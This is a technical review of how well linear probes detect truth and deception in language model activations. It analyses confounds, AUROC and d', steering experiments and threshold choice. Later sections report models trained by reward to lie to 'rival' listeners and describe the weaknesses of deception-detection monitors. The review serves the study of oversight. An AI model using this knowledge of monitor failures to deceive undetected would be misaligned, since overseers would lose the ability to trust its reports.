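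Non-normality matters much more at a strict threshold. With a false alarm rate of 1% and an AUROC of .834, the hit rate would be 17% for normal distributions and 43% for flat ones. A d' converted from AUROC is therefore unreliable for predicting how a probe will perform as an alarm.

### What the checks rule out

When Lee and colleagues removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations, detection fell to chance (AUROC .499). They count this among their evidence that the signal is genuine, but the removal almost guarantees this result, because it gives both classes the same average activation and therefore the same average on every linear score. The same thing would happen if the classes differed only in plausibility.

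The check on reply length is more informative. Length alone had an AUROC of .546 on TruthfulQA, .610 on HaluEval and .511 on FaithDial, and adjusting for it changed the probes' AUROC by at most .003. Length can't explain the results, but other differences between the replies might. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies, while the accurate ones came from conversations between people, so a probe could do well by detecting whether ChatGPT wrote the reply.

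There may also be some leakage between training and test data. Lee and colleagues used a five-way split that balanced the labels, but this does not keep all the replies to one question together. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions for its 4,135 replies. A probe trained on some replies to a question may classify the others more accurately.

The directions also differed greatly between datasets. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged about .12 between datasets and was .85 between two halves of TruthfulQA, divided by question category. Lee and colleagues infer that different types of hallucination have different directions. However, the halves of TruthfulQA also share their authors, format and labeling rules, so the same pattern would appear if each direction partly reflected how people built the dataset.

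In a small pilot, the researchers applied a TruthfulQA direction to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written. The AUROC was .477, about chance, although a probe on the ready-made replies had reached .943. Servedio et al. (2025) had already objected that many probe studies use unrealistic synthetic statements, which limits what we can learn from them about model-generated text.

### Baselines that use only the text

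Garg's floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the labels. It gives one way to check for confounds without listing them in advance. Garg calculated it for Marks and Tegmark's datasets by training classifiers on the statements' n-grams, which are short runs of characters or words. These classifiers used the same labels and training split as the probes, but no activations.

On most of the datasets, the wording alone predicted truth about as well as chance. This makes sense for statements such as "Paris is in France", because both names appear in true and false statements and the truth depends on how they are paired. For statements comparing two numbers, however, wording alone gave an accuracy of .97 to .99. In "ninety-one is larger than fifty-four", a large first number and a small second one each make the statement more likely to be true, and a classifier can add up these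 clues. A probe with an accuracy of .98 on these comparisons would therefore show almost nothing about the model.

Testing on a different kind of statement removes this advantage. When Garg trained the n-gram classifiers on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish–English translations, their accuracy was .49, compared with .97 for the published probes. The probes therefore closed (.97 − .49)/(1 − .49), or 94%, of the gap between the n-gram classifiers and perfect accuracy. N-gram classifiers trained on statements about cities and their negations scored .50 on negated translations, while the probes scored .96 to .99.

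The floor can also account for nearly all of a probe's accuracy. Garg applied the same method to published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's activations. The probes' accuracy was .94 to .98, but a baseline using n-grams of the conversation reached .92 to .98. The role-played users had written their attributes into the conversation, so the probes' high accuracy was not evidence that the model represented those attributes.

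For truth probes, a low wording floor rules out giveaways in the labeled statements, but not plausibility that the model learned in pretraining. An n-gram classifier sees a few hundred or thousand statements, and nothing in them connects Paris with France, whereas a language model has learned to expect the two names together. A probe could use that expectation to score well above the floor. Such a probe could also transfer from number comparisons to translations if the true statements were the more expected ones in both.

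A stronger baseline keeps the language model but removes the information that decides the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion. Half the conclusions followed from their premises, and a single edit made each of the others invalid. Probes tested on unfamiliar logical structures had an AUROC of .962.

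They then trained probes on activations from the conclusions alone. These still reached .817, although the validity of a conclusion can't be determined without the premises. Much of the signal came from the edits, which often produced odd statements. Negated conclusions were the easiest to spot, with an AUROC of .933 from the conclusion alone. When the edit kept the same words and only swapped the roles of the people or things in the sentence, the AUROC was .592 without the premises and .915 with them. The probe did track validity, but the pooled figure of .962 also reflected something much closer to plausibility.

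### The model's own probabilities

A probe needs access to activations, so it is worth comparing with the probabilities that the model already outputs. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, probes appeared to do much better. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, had an average AUROC of .533. Asking the model whether the reply was true and reading the probability of "true" gave .660, compared with .952 for the best single-layer probe.

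These comparisons depend heavily on how researchers read the output. On HaluEval, for example, perplexity had an AUROC of .445, while asking the model gave .812. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions in each of five models. They then scored each new answer by how far its activations lay along that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this method chose the right answer 61% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The baseline, which chose the answer whose text had the highest average log probability, was right 41% of the time.

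For individual question-answer pairs from the same model, the AUROC was .693 for the direction (d' = 0.71) and .578 for log probability (d' = 0.28). The direction did better when choosing among four answers to one question. It was correct 61% of the time, which implies a d' of about 1.2 under the standard model. Shifts in the scores of all answers to a question would explain the difference, since they lower the pooled AUROC but don't affect choices within a question.

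On TruthfulQA, Armstrong and colleagues found a much larger lead. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 80% of the time with the direction and 29% with log probability. But this lead required a direction calculated from TruthfulQA questions. For the three smallest models, a direction calculated from ARC-Challenge improved on log probability by only 5 to 13 percentage points on TruthfulQA.

The log probability of an answer's text may also understate what the output contains. A model can favor the right answer and still give that text a low probability, because the answer can be phrased in many other ways.

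Even when a probe scores higher than the model's output, measuring how much the activations add to the output requires comparing the output alone with the output and activations combined.

Villuri and colleagues also found that a trained probe beat the output, but its lead shrank in larger models. Their output score was the gap between the model's internal scores for YES and NO, from which it computes their probabilities. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its answers contained no information about validity. Yet the gap had an AUROC of .887, compared with .964 for the probe:

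| Model | Output AUROC | Probe AUROC | Probe's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | .887 | .964 | .076 | .057 to .096 |
| Qwen3-4B | .979 | .989 | .010 | .001 to .019 |
| Qwen3-8B | .980 | .989 | .008 | .000 to .019 |

Villuri and colleagues also measured a d' of 1.72 along the smallest model's own YES-NO direction and 2.28 along the best probe direction. Most of the apparent hidden knowledge was therefore already in the model's output, but a badly placed threshold obscured it. This result may not extend to ordinary truth probes, because the premises in this task contained everything the model needed. They cite an earlier measurement of a 40% relative gap between internal and output knowledge on factual questions, where the model has to recall the facts.

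Three other papers on a related task, predicting whether a model's answer is correct, combined activations with simpler information or compared the two:

- In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to the output increased AUROC by .029 for Qwen and .060 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. On a task about whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were only .002 and .004. Knowing which identifier it was already gave an AUROC of .983 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement.
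- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations added .153 to the AUROC of log probabilities on logic problems. Once the baseline also included six facts about each problem, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, the gain fell to about .05.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared activations with features of the prompt, including the category of question. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher overall and 2.5 points lower among obscure questions, and both differences were within the noise.

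In the last two cases, a probe could have scored well by detecting which questions were hard. A baseline that used only log probabilities would not have revealed this, so a good baseline needs to include both the model's output and the obvious features of the question.

### Labels and facts the model never learned

All these scores also depend on how the answers were labeled. Villuri and colleagues initially labeled written conclusions correct if they contained the right keywords, and probes seemed to predict correctness well. But ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted it slightly better, with an AUROC of .870 compared with .856. When two stronger language models judged the answers instead, the share counted as correct under the strict rule fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features then reached .947 and the probe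 only .818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could spot without examining the model's internals.

Even perfectly accurate labels describe the world rather than what a model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo" in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. The statement is false, but a model trained on no text about Bissau has no basis for treating it as false.

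This kind of ignorance lowers a probe's measured sensitivity. Suppose a probe has a d' of 3 for facts the model knows, but gives true and false statements about unfamiliar facts the same middling scores. If the model knows 80% of the facts in the test set, the pooled AUROC falls from .98 to .92, which corresponds to a d' of about 2, even though the probe's d' is still 3 for the facts the model knows. Training on unfamiliar facts causes a different problem, because it pushes the probe toward any other feature that separates the labels.

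Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested how probes classify statements that have no right answer. They invented names and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they used alongside real statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They tested 16 open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The ordinary probes were trained to answer only "true" or "false", so the researchers added a calibration step that let them return no definite answer. The probes still confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false. A high d' between true and false statements doesn't show how a probe will classify a third kind of statement.

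Their alternative trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", using every token in the statement. These probes classified statements more accurately and transferred better to new topics. If truth lay along a single axis, the "true" and "false" directions would be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. The directions were not fully opposed, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

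This conclusion is doubtful, because including the invented statements could produce the same result. Each probe separates its own class from the other two, so both the "true" and "false" directions will tilt away from whatever distinguishes the invented names. If the average activations of the three classes were equally far apart, the cosine would be −.5 in the simplest case, even if true and false statements were symmetric about a midpoint. The "neither" direction may mostly detect unfamiliar names.

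Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer some support for this reading. They found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. When a model made a mistake while drawing on what it had learned about the subject, its activations largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Mistakes that didn't draw on such knowledge formed a distinct cluster and were easy to detect. A probe would get a high AUROC on a test set full of these easily detected mistakes, even if it missed most mistakes about familiar subjects.

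### How prediction could produce a truth direction

A model trained only to predict text may still benefit from keeping track of truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that recognizes one can better predict what comes next. They checked this in a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event really happened. About 2% of the events with a definite label had not happened, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

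They built a small artificial version of this situation. Each training example had four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Both attributes were correct in a fraction ρ of the examples and random in the rest. A model can predict the last token better if it distinguishes the two kinds of example. This can reduce its loss on that token by at most the entropy of ρ, which is one bit when half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

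A transformer with a single layer learned to do this, in roughly the following way:

1. It memorizes the correct attribute for each subject.
2. When it reads a subject and an attribute, it combines them with opposite signs. If the attribute is the one it expects, the two largely cancel, leaving a shorter list of activations in the geometric sense. If not, both remain.
3. A normalization step rescales all activations to the same length. This enlarges whatever else is present in the true case, including the prediction for the second attribute, so the model becomes more confident.

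The rescaling also places true and false examples on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so a linear probe can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no such boundary exists in their simplified model without normalization. In training runs with 99% true examples, the transformer memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on real sentences went through the same two stages.

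Part of the account also fits Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model. When two false sentences preceded a factual one, the model assigned the correct answer less than a quarter of the probability it assigned after true sentences. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences raised that probability again. This is evidence that the model uses such a direction, though Ravfogel and colleagues do not expect a large model to compute it the way their small one does.

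The toy model gives less reason for confidence about what a truth probe measures. Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute as the one that appears most often with its subject in training, so the direction records whether the text matched the model's prediction. A misconception that appeared more often in the training data than the correct answer would count as true. In the artificial data, the true statements are always the ones that match the model's prediction, so no probe score could show whether the direction tracks truth or prediction.

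## Probe tests that set truth against plausibility and other confounds

The first widely discussed failure of truth probes involved negation. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that these probes failed on statements containing "not", and Marks and Tegmark add that the unsupervised probes of Burns and colleagues have similar trouble. Negation is a hard test because it reverses a sentence's truth while leaving its wording almost unchanged. A probe that detects only how strongly Paris is associated with France will score "Paris is not in France" about as highly as "Paris is in France".

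*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar and colleagues, shows that contrast-consistent search, which trains probes without labels, often finds whichever feature is most prominent, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt, rather than truth.

### Truth against text probability

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to limit confounds. For each false statement about a city, they drew the wrong country at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. China therefore ended about as many false statements as true ones, and detecting the country would not help a probe tell them apart. They also balanced statements of the form "A and B". If each half were true 50% of the time, only a quarter of the combined statements would be true, so they made each half true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that half of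 the combined statements would be true.

They then measured how closely truth followed the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave each statement. The correlation was strongly positive for plain statements and strongly negative for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still considers "France" the most probable country. For a balanced dataset with equal spreads, a correlation of r corresponds to a d' of 2r/√(1 − r²), so we can work out how well log probability would do as a truth probe:

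| Statements | Correlation with truth | d' | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| City is in country | .85 | 3.2 | .99 |
| Spanish word means English word | .95 | 6.1 | over .999 |
| City is not in country | −.63 | −1.6 | .13 |
| Spanish word does not mean English word | −.89 | −3.9 | .003 |

On the plain sets, log probability would match or beat nearly any published probe. On the negated sets, it would rank the statements backwards.

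To see how a real plausibility probe would behave, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 snippets of text that made no factual claim. Each snippet ended with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B. These probes were accurate on the plain translations but did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth were negatively correlated. The plausibility reader's ranking reversed in the same way when its 80/20 split was flipped.

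Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations were 96 to 99% accurate on negated translations, even though log probability would have misclassified nearly all of those statements. This is strong evidence that the models represent something about truth beyond how probable a sentence is.

Including both kinds of statement in the training set matters a great deal. Garg lists accuracies of 7% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter model when Marks and Tegmark's probes were trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y". Because Marks and Tegmark center their data and use probes without an intercept, c is 0 on a balanced dataset and d' is 2z(accuracy) under the standard model. The d' values are therefore −3.0 for the smaller model and 0.25 for the larger one.

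The smaller model's probe separated the new true and false statements very well, but it scored the false ones higher. It had probably learned to detect whether the larger number came first, which makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. The larger model's probe had almost no sensitivity in either direction, as we would expect if it responded about equally to number order and truth and the two effects canceled out.

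The choice of layer can have the same effect. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true city statements is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association", which correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones.

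In the later study *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) both trained and tested probes on negated statements, and the AUROC was no lower than for the original statements. This supports the view that the negation failures came from the probes' training data, not because the model lacked the information.

### Steering along the "likely" direction

Researchers often respond to doubts about a probe by testing whether its direction affects the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark did this with plain Spanish translations. They added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then asked the model to label each statement TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labeled true statements FALSE as confidently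 as it normally labels false ones.

The table gives the results for difference-of-means probes:

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negations | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

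The direction from likely and unlikely text shifted the smaller model's answers substantially, although the text had no factual content. In that model, it had a larger effect than the direction from number comparisons when shifting answers on false statements toward "true", and about the same effect when shifting answers on true statements toward "false". Yet probes trained on the number comparisons were over 95% accurate on these translations.

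Marks and Tegmark point to the likely reason, which is that truth and probability correlate at .95 on plain translations. A push towards either "probable" or "true" would therefore be expected to produce the answer TRUE. Repeating the experiment on negated translations could help separate the two explanations. The current result shows that a direction can influence a model's answers about truth without being a truth direction. The result also depends on how the probe was trained, since the logistic regression probe for likely text had almost no effect on the smaller model (.05 and .08).

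### Instructions, personas and likelihood

Log probability is only one of the properties that accompany truth in training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Maximilian von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier work, plus a version of one of them adapted to chat, on three datasets that each set truth against a different confound:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds the model considers the wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one, and it did so in all 100 pairs.
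- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions say that her reply may agree or disagree with that belief, and the probe scores the answers 42 and 13.
- **Compliance.** The instructions require a particular kind of bracket around the answer to a sum. The correct answer comes in the wrong brackets and the incorrect answer in the right ones.

Two further tests use replies that contradict basic facts. The researchers asked each of three models roughly 1,500 questions and had it answer once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. The first test leaves each reply under the prompt that produced it, so a probe could get an AUROC of 1 just by recognizing the prompt. The second, the shared-persona test, puts both the true and false replies under the persona's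 prompt.

These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with higher scores for factually correct replies:

| Training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Original prompts | Shared persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | .982 | .621 | .070 | .628 | .607 |
| Factual statements in a chat | 1.000 | .791 | .105 | .899 | .885 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | .993 | .141 | .901 | .328 |
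| Truthful and dishonest chat replies | .639 | 1.000 | .032 | .906 | .901 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | .980 | .976 |

The probe trained on plain statements is the closest to Marks and Tegmark's. Under the standard model, its d' was 3.0 when truth opposed likelihood and −2.1 when truth opposed compliance. A researcher who ran only the first test would have concluded that the probe detected truth very well. With 200 correct and 200 incorrect answers, sampling error on the .070 is only about ±.03 if the items are independent.

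Like the mixed reader from earlier, this probe may still be sensitive to truth. The compliance test contains only two of the four possible combinations, correct answers in the wrong brackets and incorrect answers in the right ones. If truth raised a probe's score by 2 standard deviations and compliance raised it by 4.1, its AUROC would be about .07 on this test but .92 among answers with the same brackets. A perfect score is ambiguous too, because a probe that responds to compliance can still pass if it responds much more strongly to truth. Adding correct answers in the right brackets and incorrect answers in the wrong ones would complete the crossed design with little extra work.

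For the persona replies, the published results do allow such a comparison. Von Klinski and colleagues also put both replies under the helpful assistant's prompt. There the true reply is the one that fits the prompt, while under the persona's prompt the false reply fits. Let a be the separation that comes from truth and b the separation that comes from fitting the prompt, which combines likelihood, compliance and agreement with the persona. If both effects are the same size in the two settings, d' is a + b under the assistant's prompt and a − b under the persona's. Half the sum is a, and half the difference is b. Converting the AUROCs to d' gives rough values, since each AUROC is an average over 15 personas:

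| Training data | AUROC, assistant prompt | AUROC, persona prompt | Truth (a) | Fit with prompt (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements in a chat | .976 | .885 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Truthful and dishonest chat replies | .986 | .901 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | .991 | .328 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| New probe | .978 | .976 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

The "Did you lie?" probe fell below chance under the persona's prompt because it responded more to fit than to truth, but it was still considerably sensitive to truth. By this measure, the first two probes responded mostly to truth, or to something correlated with it in these replies.

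That qualification matters because the replies also differ in style. An assistant wrote every true reply, and a persona wrote every false one. On the Moon landing, for example, the assistant appeals to "expert consensus" and the conspiracy theorist begins with "It's obvious". A probe that detected the assistant's style would get a high value of *a* without detecting truth. A classifier trained only on the words of the replies, like Garg's wording floor, would show how much style could contribute to that value.

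### A probe trained against the confounds

The new probe in these tables is a logistic regression trained on simple facts, their negations, and yes/no questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the factually wrong answer. For example, the prompt might tell the model to always answer "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers to these questions, labeled by whether they are factually correct. The false answer follows the instruction and gets more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability, so the probe can't classify these examples by detecting compliance or likelihood.

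Its perfect scores on the confounder tests are therefore expected, as von Klinski and colleagues say. The persona results are more informative because the training set contained no personas. Removing the forced wrong answers from the training data lowered the AUROC from .976 to .885 under the shared persona and from 1.000 to .105 on the compliance test.

The new probe was weakest on fictional personas. Under the wizard persona's prompt, its AUROC was .892 on Llama and .693 on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suggest that the models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them became entangled with facts about the real one.

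A probe can pass all three confounder tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had AUROCs of 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and .990 for compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each reply kept its original prompt, but only .171 (a d' of −1.3) under the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find.

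The definition of a lie may also partly explain the result. A reply counts as a lie here if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, but a committed flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is lying according to his own beliefs. Because this probe reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", its scores may reflect the persona's beliefs. If replies were labeled according to those beliefs, the same scores would have an AUROC of .829. The probe's success on the Nora test counts against this explanation, although a one-line description of a private belief may affect a model less than a full role.

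Results also do not carry over reliably between models. The probe trained on plain statements had an AUROC of .621 for persona belief on Llama, .906 on Gemma 3 and .001 on Gemma 4, even though the recipe and training statements were the same each time.

Chat formatting can shift a truth probe's scores without reversing them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a probe on plain text and applied it to chats. They report that the offset of the scores changed but the direction did not, which is a criterion shift, so they compared gaps between scores and did not interpret the absolute values. The plain-statement probe's AUROC on Llama was only .628, which an offset alone cannot explain because it does not lower AUROC within one format. Most of the loss came from the choice of token. Reading the activations at the marker that ends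 the assistant's turn, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised the AUROC to .900.

### Fitting a probe on both allies and rivals

In the secret-bit game that Jayabahu studied, truth is completely confounded with the answer that the task prescribes on ally trials, where the two always have the same label. Probes fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of .006 on rival trials, which corresponds to a d' of about −3.6. Their scores separated the two values of the bit almost perfectly but in reverse. Flipping the sign of the scores would have made the probes excellent at detecting truth on rival trials but terrible at it on ally trials.

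The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000, so it cannot be doing this. It also cannot be using a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the listener's identity. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the two can reproduce this exclusive-or. The probe must therefore use some further feature, such as the bit itself.

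When truth and the prescribed answer have identical labels in training, a probe can end up following either one. In five versions of the game, models trained by reward lied to rivals on at least 99.6% of trials, and the ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of .056 or less. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. For those models, the ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of .815 and .969, so they mostly followed the truth, even though the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth.

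Refitting a probe for every condition is another confound. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B under 14 system prompts that told it how to treat rivals. When each prompt had its own probe, AUROCs on rival trials ranged from .080 to 1.000. With a single probe fitted under a separate reference prompt, they ranged from .875 to 1.000, so most of the apparent difference between prompts came from the refitting.

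The author says the greatest limitation is that the probe may only be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities under a rule that varied. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial were at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, so they were not just reading a word copied from the prompt. They also scored .93 to .98 on question templates they had not seen. But the models in this version lied to rivals on only some of the trials, and three attempts to use reward to train a model to lie consistently failed. The remedy also requires labeled examples of deception, and someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may not have any.

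Adding the successful probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. Marks and Tegmark's "likely" direction showed the opposite pattern, identifying truth poorly but moving answers well. Jayabahu also cautions that adding the same amount to every trial might only make a model more likely to give one particular answer. In signal detection terms, this would be a criterion shift in the model's answers, which is not evidence that the model uses the direction to tell true from false.

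### Unfamiliar wording

The tests so far change which statements are plausible. Haller and colleagues instead changed how familiar the wording was and tried to keep the meaning the same. They added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences in the word order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured each version's average perplexity, then trained and tested new probes on it. In all, they fitted more than 2,000 probes to ten models.

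For Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes, small neural networks and the model's own probability of "true" all had AUROCs of at least .96 on the original version of a set of simple true and false statements. All three AUROCs fell as average perplexity rose. They fell on all four datasets and in all the model families, though the size of the drop varied greatly among families. Restricting one dataset to questions the model answered correctly raised the AUROCs, but they still fell about as steeply as perplexity rose.

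The decline is a loss of sensitivity. Each AUROC compares true and false statements altered in the same way, so a general drop in scores for odd wording would not affect it. The researchers also trained a new probe for each version, so the decline cannot be due to a probe direction that transferred poorly.

It is less clear that perplexity causes the drop in AUROC. Translation barely changed perplexity but, for a given change in perplexity, lowered AUROC more than the other alterations did. Typos can also destroy information. If a misspelled name no longer identifies a city, even an ideal probe would do worse. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the paper gives slopes of −1.76 and −.53 in two analyses of the same model, dataset and type of probe.

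In the earlier regression, this finding would appear mainly as an interaction between truth and plausibility (β3). Truth would still have an effect at each level of plausibility, so the finding doesn't mean that the probes were detecting familiarity instead of truth. But a probe tested only on textbook sentences will seem more sensitive than it would be on the text people actually write.

### Plausibility and grammar

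Plausibility is a more serious confound because models represent it in a form that linear probes can read. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on sentences about invented events, which can be plausible or implausible but are not facts. In the later layers, the probes almost perfectly separated possible events, such as a teacher buying a laptop, from impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less accurate on events that were merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny.

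These probes had a problem similar to the one with negation. When the researchers trained them on active sentences and tested them on passive ones, or the other way round, accuracy fell below chance in the early layers. A probe that relied on the person coming first would get passive sentences such as "The laptop was bought by the teacher" wrong. Training on both forms fixed the problem.

Kauf and colleagues also found that log probability is a poor measure of plausibility across different sentences. Within a pair, the models gave the possible event the higher probability 96% of the time on average. But across all pairs, the probabilities of plausible and implausible sentences overlapped heavily, because word frequency and sentence length also affected them. When a truth dataset contains matched pairs, comparing probabilities within each pair will therefore control for plausibility better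 than sorting all the statements by log probability.

Swapping the roles in a sentence can also remove most of the plausibility cue, as Villuri and colleagues did in the logic task described earlier. In a further control across all kinds of conclusion, they replaced the premises with those of a different problem. The AUROC was .828, close to the figure for the conclusion alone and well below the .962 with the right premises. The probe's advantage therefore depended on premises relevant to the conclusion.

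Li and Kim (2026) ran a more complete test of the same kind on grammar. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, they trained difference-of-means probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable, so a probe might detect only probability. To check for this, they trained some probes on the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected only probability should then have learned the wrong direction and failed on ordinary sentences. The largest drop in average accuracy for any model was 3.19 percentage points.

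They also trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.06 points, and by no more than 4.34 points in any model. The loss is small, but the probes averaged only about 67% on English even in the five strongest models. At that level, a one-point loss could come from either a drop in d' from about 0.86 to 0.80, if c were 0, or a small criterion shift.

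Researchers could train truth probes in the same way, using improbable truths and probable falsehoods. Von Klinski and colleagues' forced wrong answers come close to this, but they cover only short answers to yes/no questions.

### Recovering d' and c from published results

Signal detection theory asks for hit and false alarm rates, or for the scores themselves, in every combination of truth and confound. None of these studies gives those rates for truth probes in its main results. The published figures allow the following:

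| Study | Main measure | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Accuracy on centered data | Estimate under the standard model | Set to about 0 by centering |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | AUROC | Estimate under the standard model | Not recoverable |
| Jayabahu | AUROC on rival trials | Estimate, unless AUROC is 1 | Not recoverable |
| Haller and colleagues | AUROC | Estimate under the standard model | Not recoverable |
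| Kauf and colleagues | Accuracy | Minimum only | Not recoverable |
| Li and Kim | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | Minimum only | Not recoverable |

Reversed rankings and losses of sensitivity change AUROC, which is why these papers can report so many of them, but criterion shifts do not. In Jayabahu's experiment with 14 prompts, the unchanged probe's accuracy on ally trials ranged from .792 to 1.000. The lower figures could come from a misplaced threshold or from overlapping scores.

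Marks and Tegmark's centering has a different drawback. It removes any overall shift in scores between datasets, so their results cannot show whether a threshold chosen on statements about cities would work on translations. Someone using a probe on a single new statement has no dataset average to subtract.

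## Fixed thresholds, changing contexts and changing base rates

Anyone who uses a truth probe on one statement at a time needs a threshold chosen in advance. Researchers choose it in several ways, each with its own assumption:

| Threshold | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The intercept from training | New scores have the same midpoint and base rate as the training scores |
| The average score of the test set | Half the test statements are true |
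| The score that half the test statements exceed | Half the test statements are true |
| The best cutoff on the test set | Someone has already labeled the test set |
| A fixed false alarm rate on harmless text | Harmless text in use will score like the harmless text in the sample |

The 2024 LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise* mostly avoids choosing a threshold by using a forced choice between a correct and an incorrect statement from the same group. For two datasets without such groups, it uses the best cutoff on the ROC curve. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes for harmful requests, points out that a probe can rank pairs well even when no single threshold works for all of them.

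### What centering hides

Marks and Tegmark's centering sets the threshold at the average score of the test set. Suppose a probe has a d' of 2 and a threshold midway between the two means, and a change of format then lowers every score by one standard deviation. With the old threshold, the hit rate falls from 84% to 50%, the false alarm rate falls from 16% to 2%, and c rises from 0 to 1. Accuracy on a balanced set drops from 84% to 74%. If the researcher centers the new scores on their own mean, all these figures return to their old values, so the results no longer show the shift.

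Centering also makes c depend on the test set's base rate, just as a boundary through the average training activation depends on the training set's base rate. With a d' of 2 and 10% of statements true, c is −0.8, and the probe calls 42% of the false statements true. Calling the top-scoring half of the statements true has the same problem. If 10 of 100 statements are true, even a perfect probe would call 40 false statements true.

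Neither method is wrong for a balanced test set if the question is only whether the probe separates true from false statements.

### The deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues

Choosing a threshold that gives a fixed false alarm rate on harmless text doesn't require labeled lies or a balanced test set. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, counting a hit when a probe flags a deceptive reply. The researchers trained their probes on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and scored each reply by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. AUROCs on their test sets ranged from .96 to .999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the probe caught 96% of the deceptive replies in a role-play dataset.

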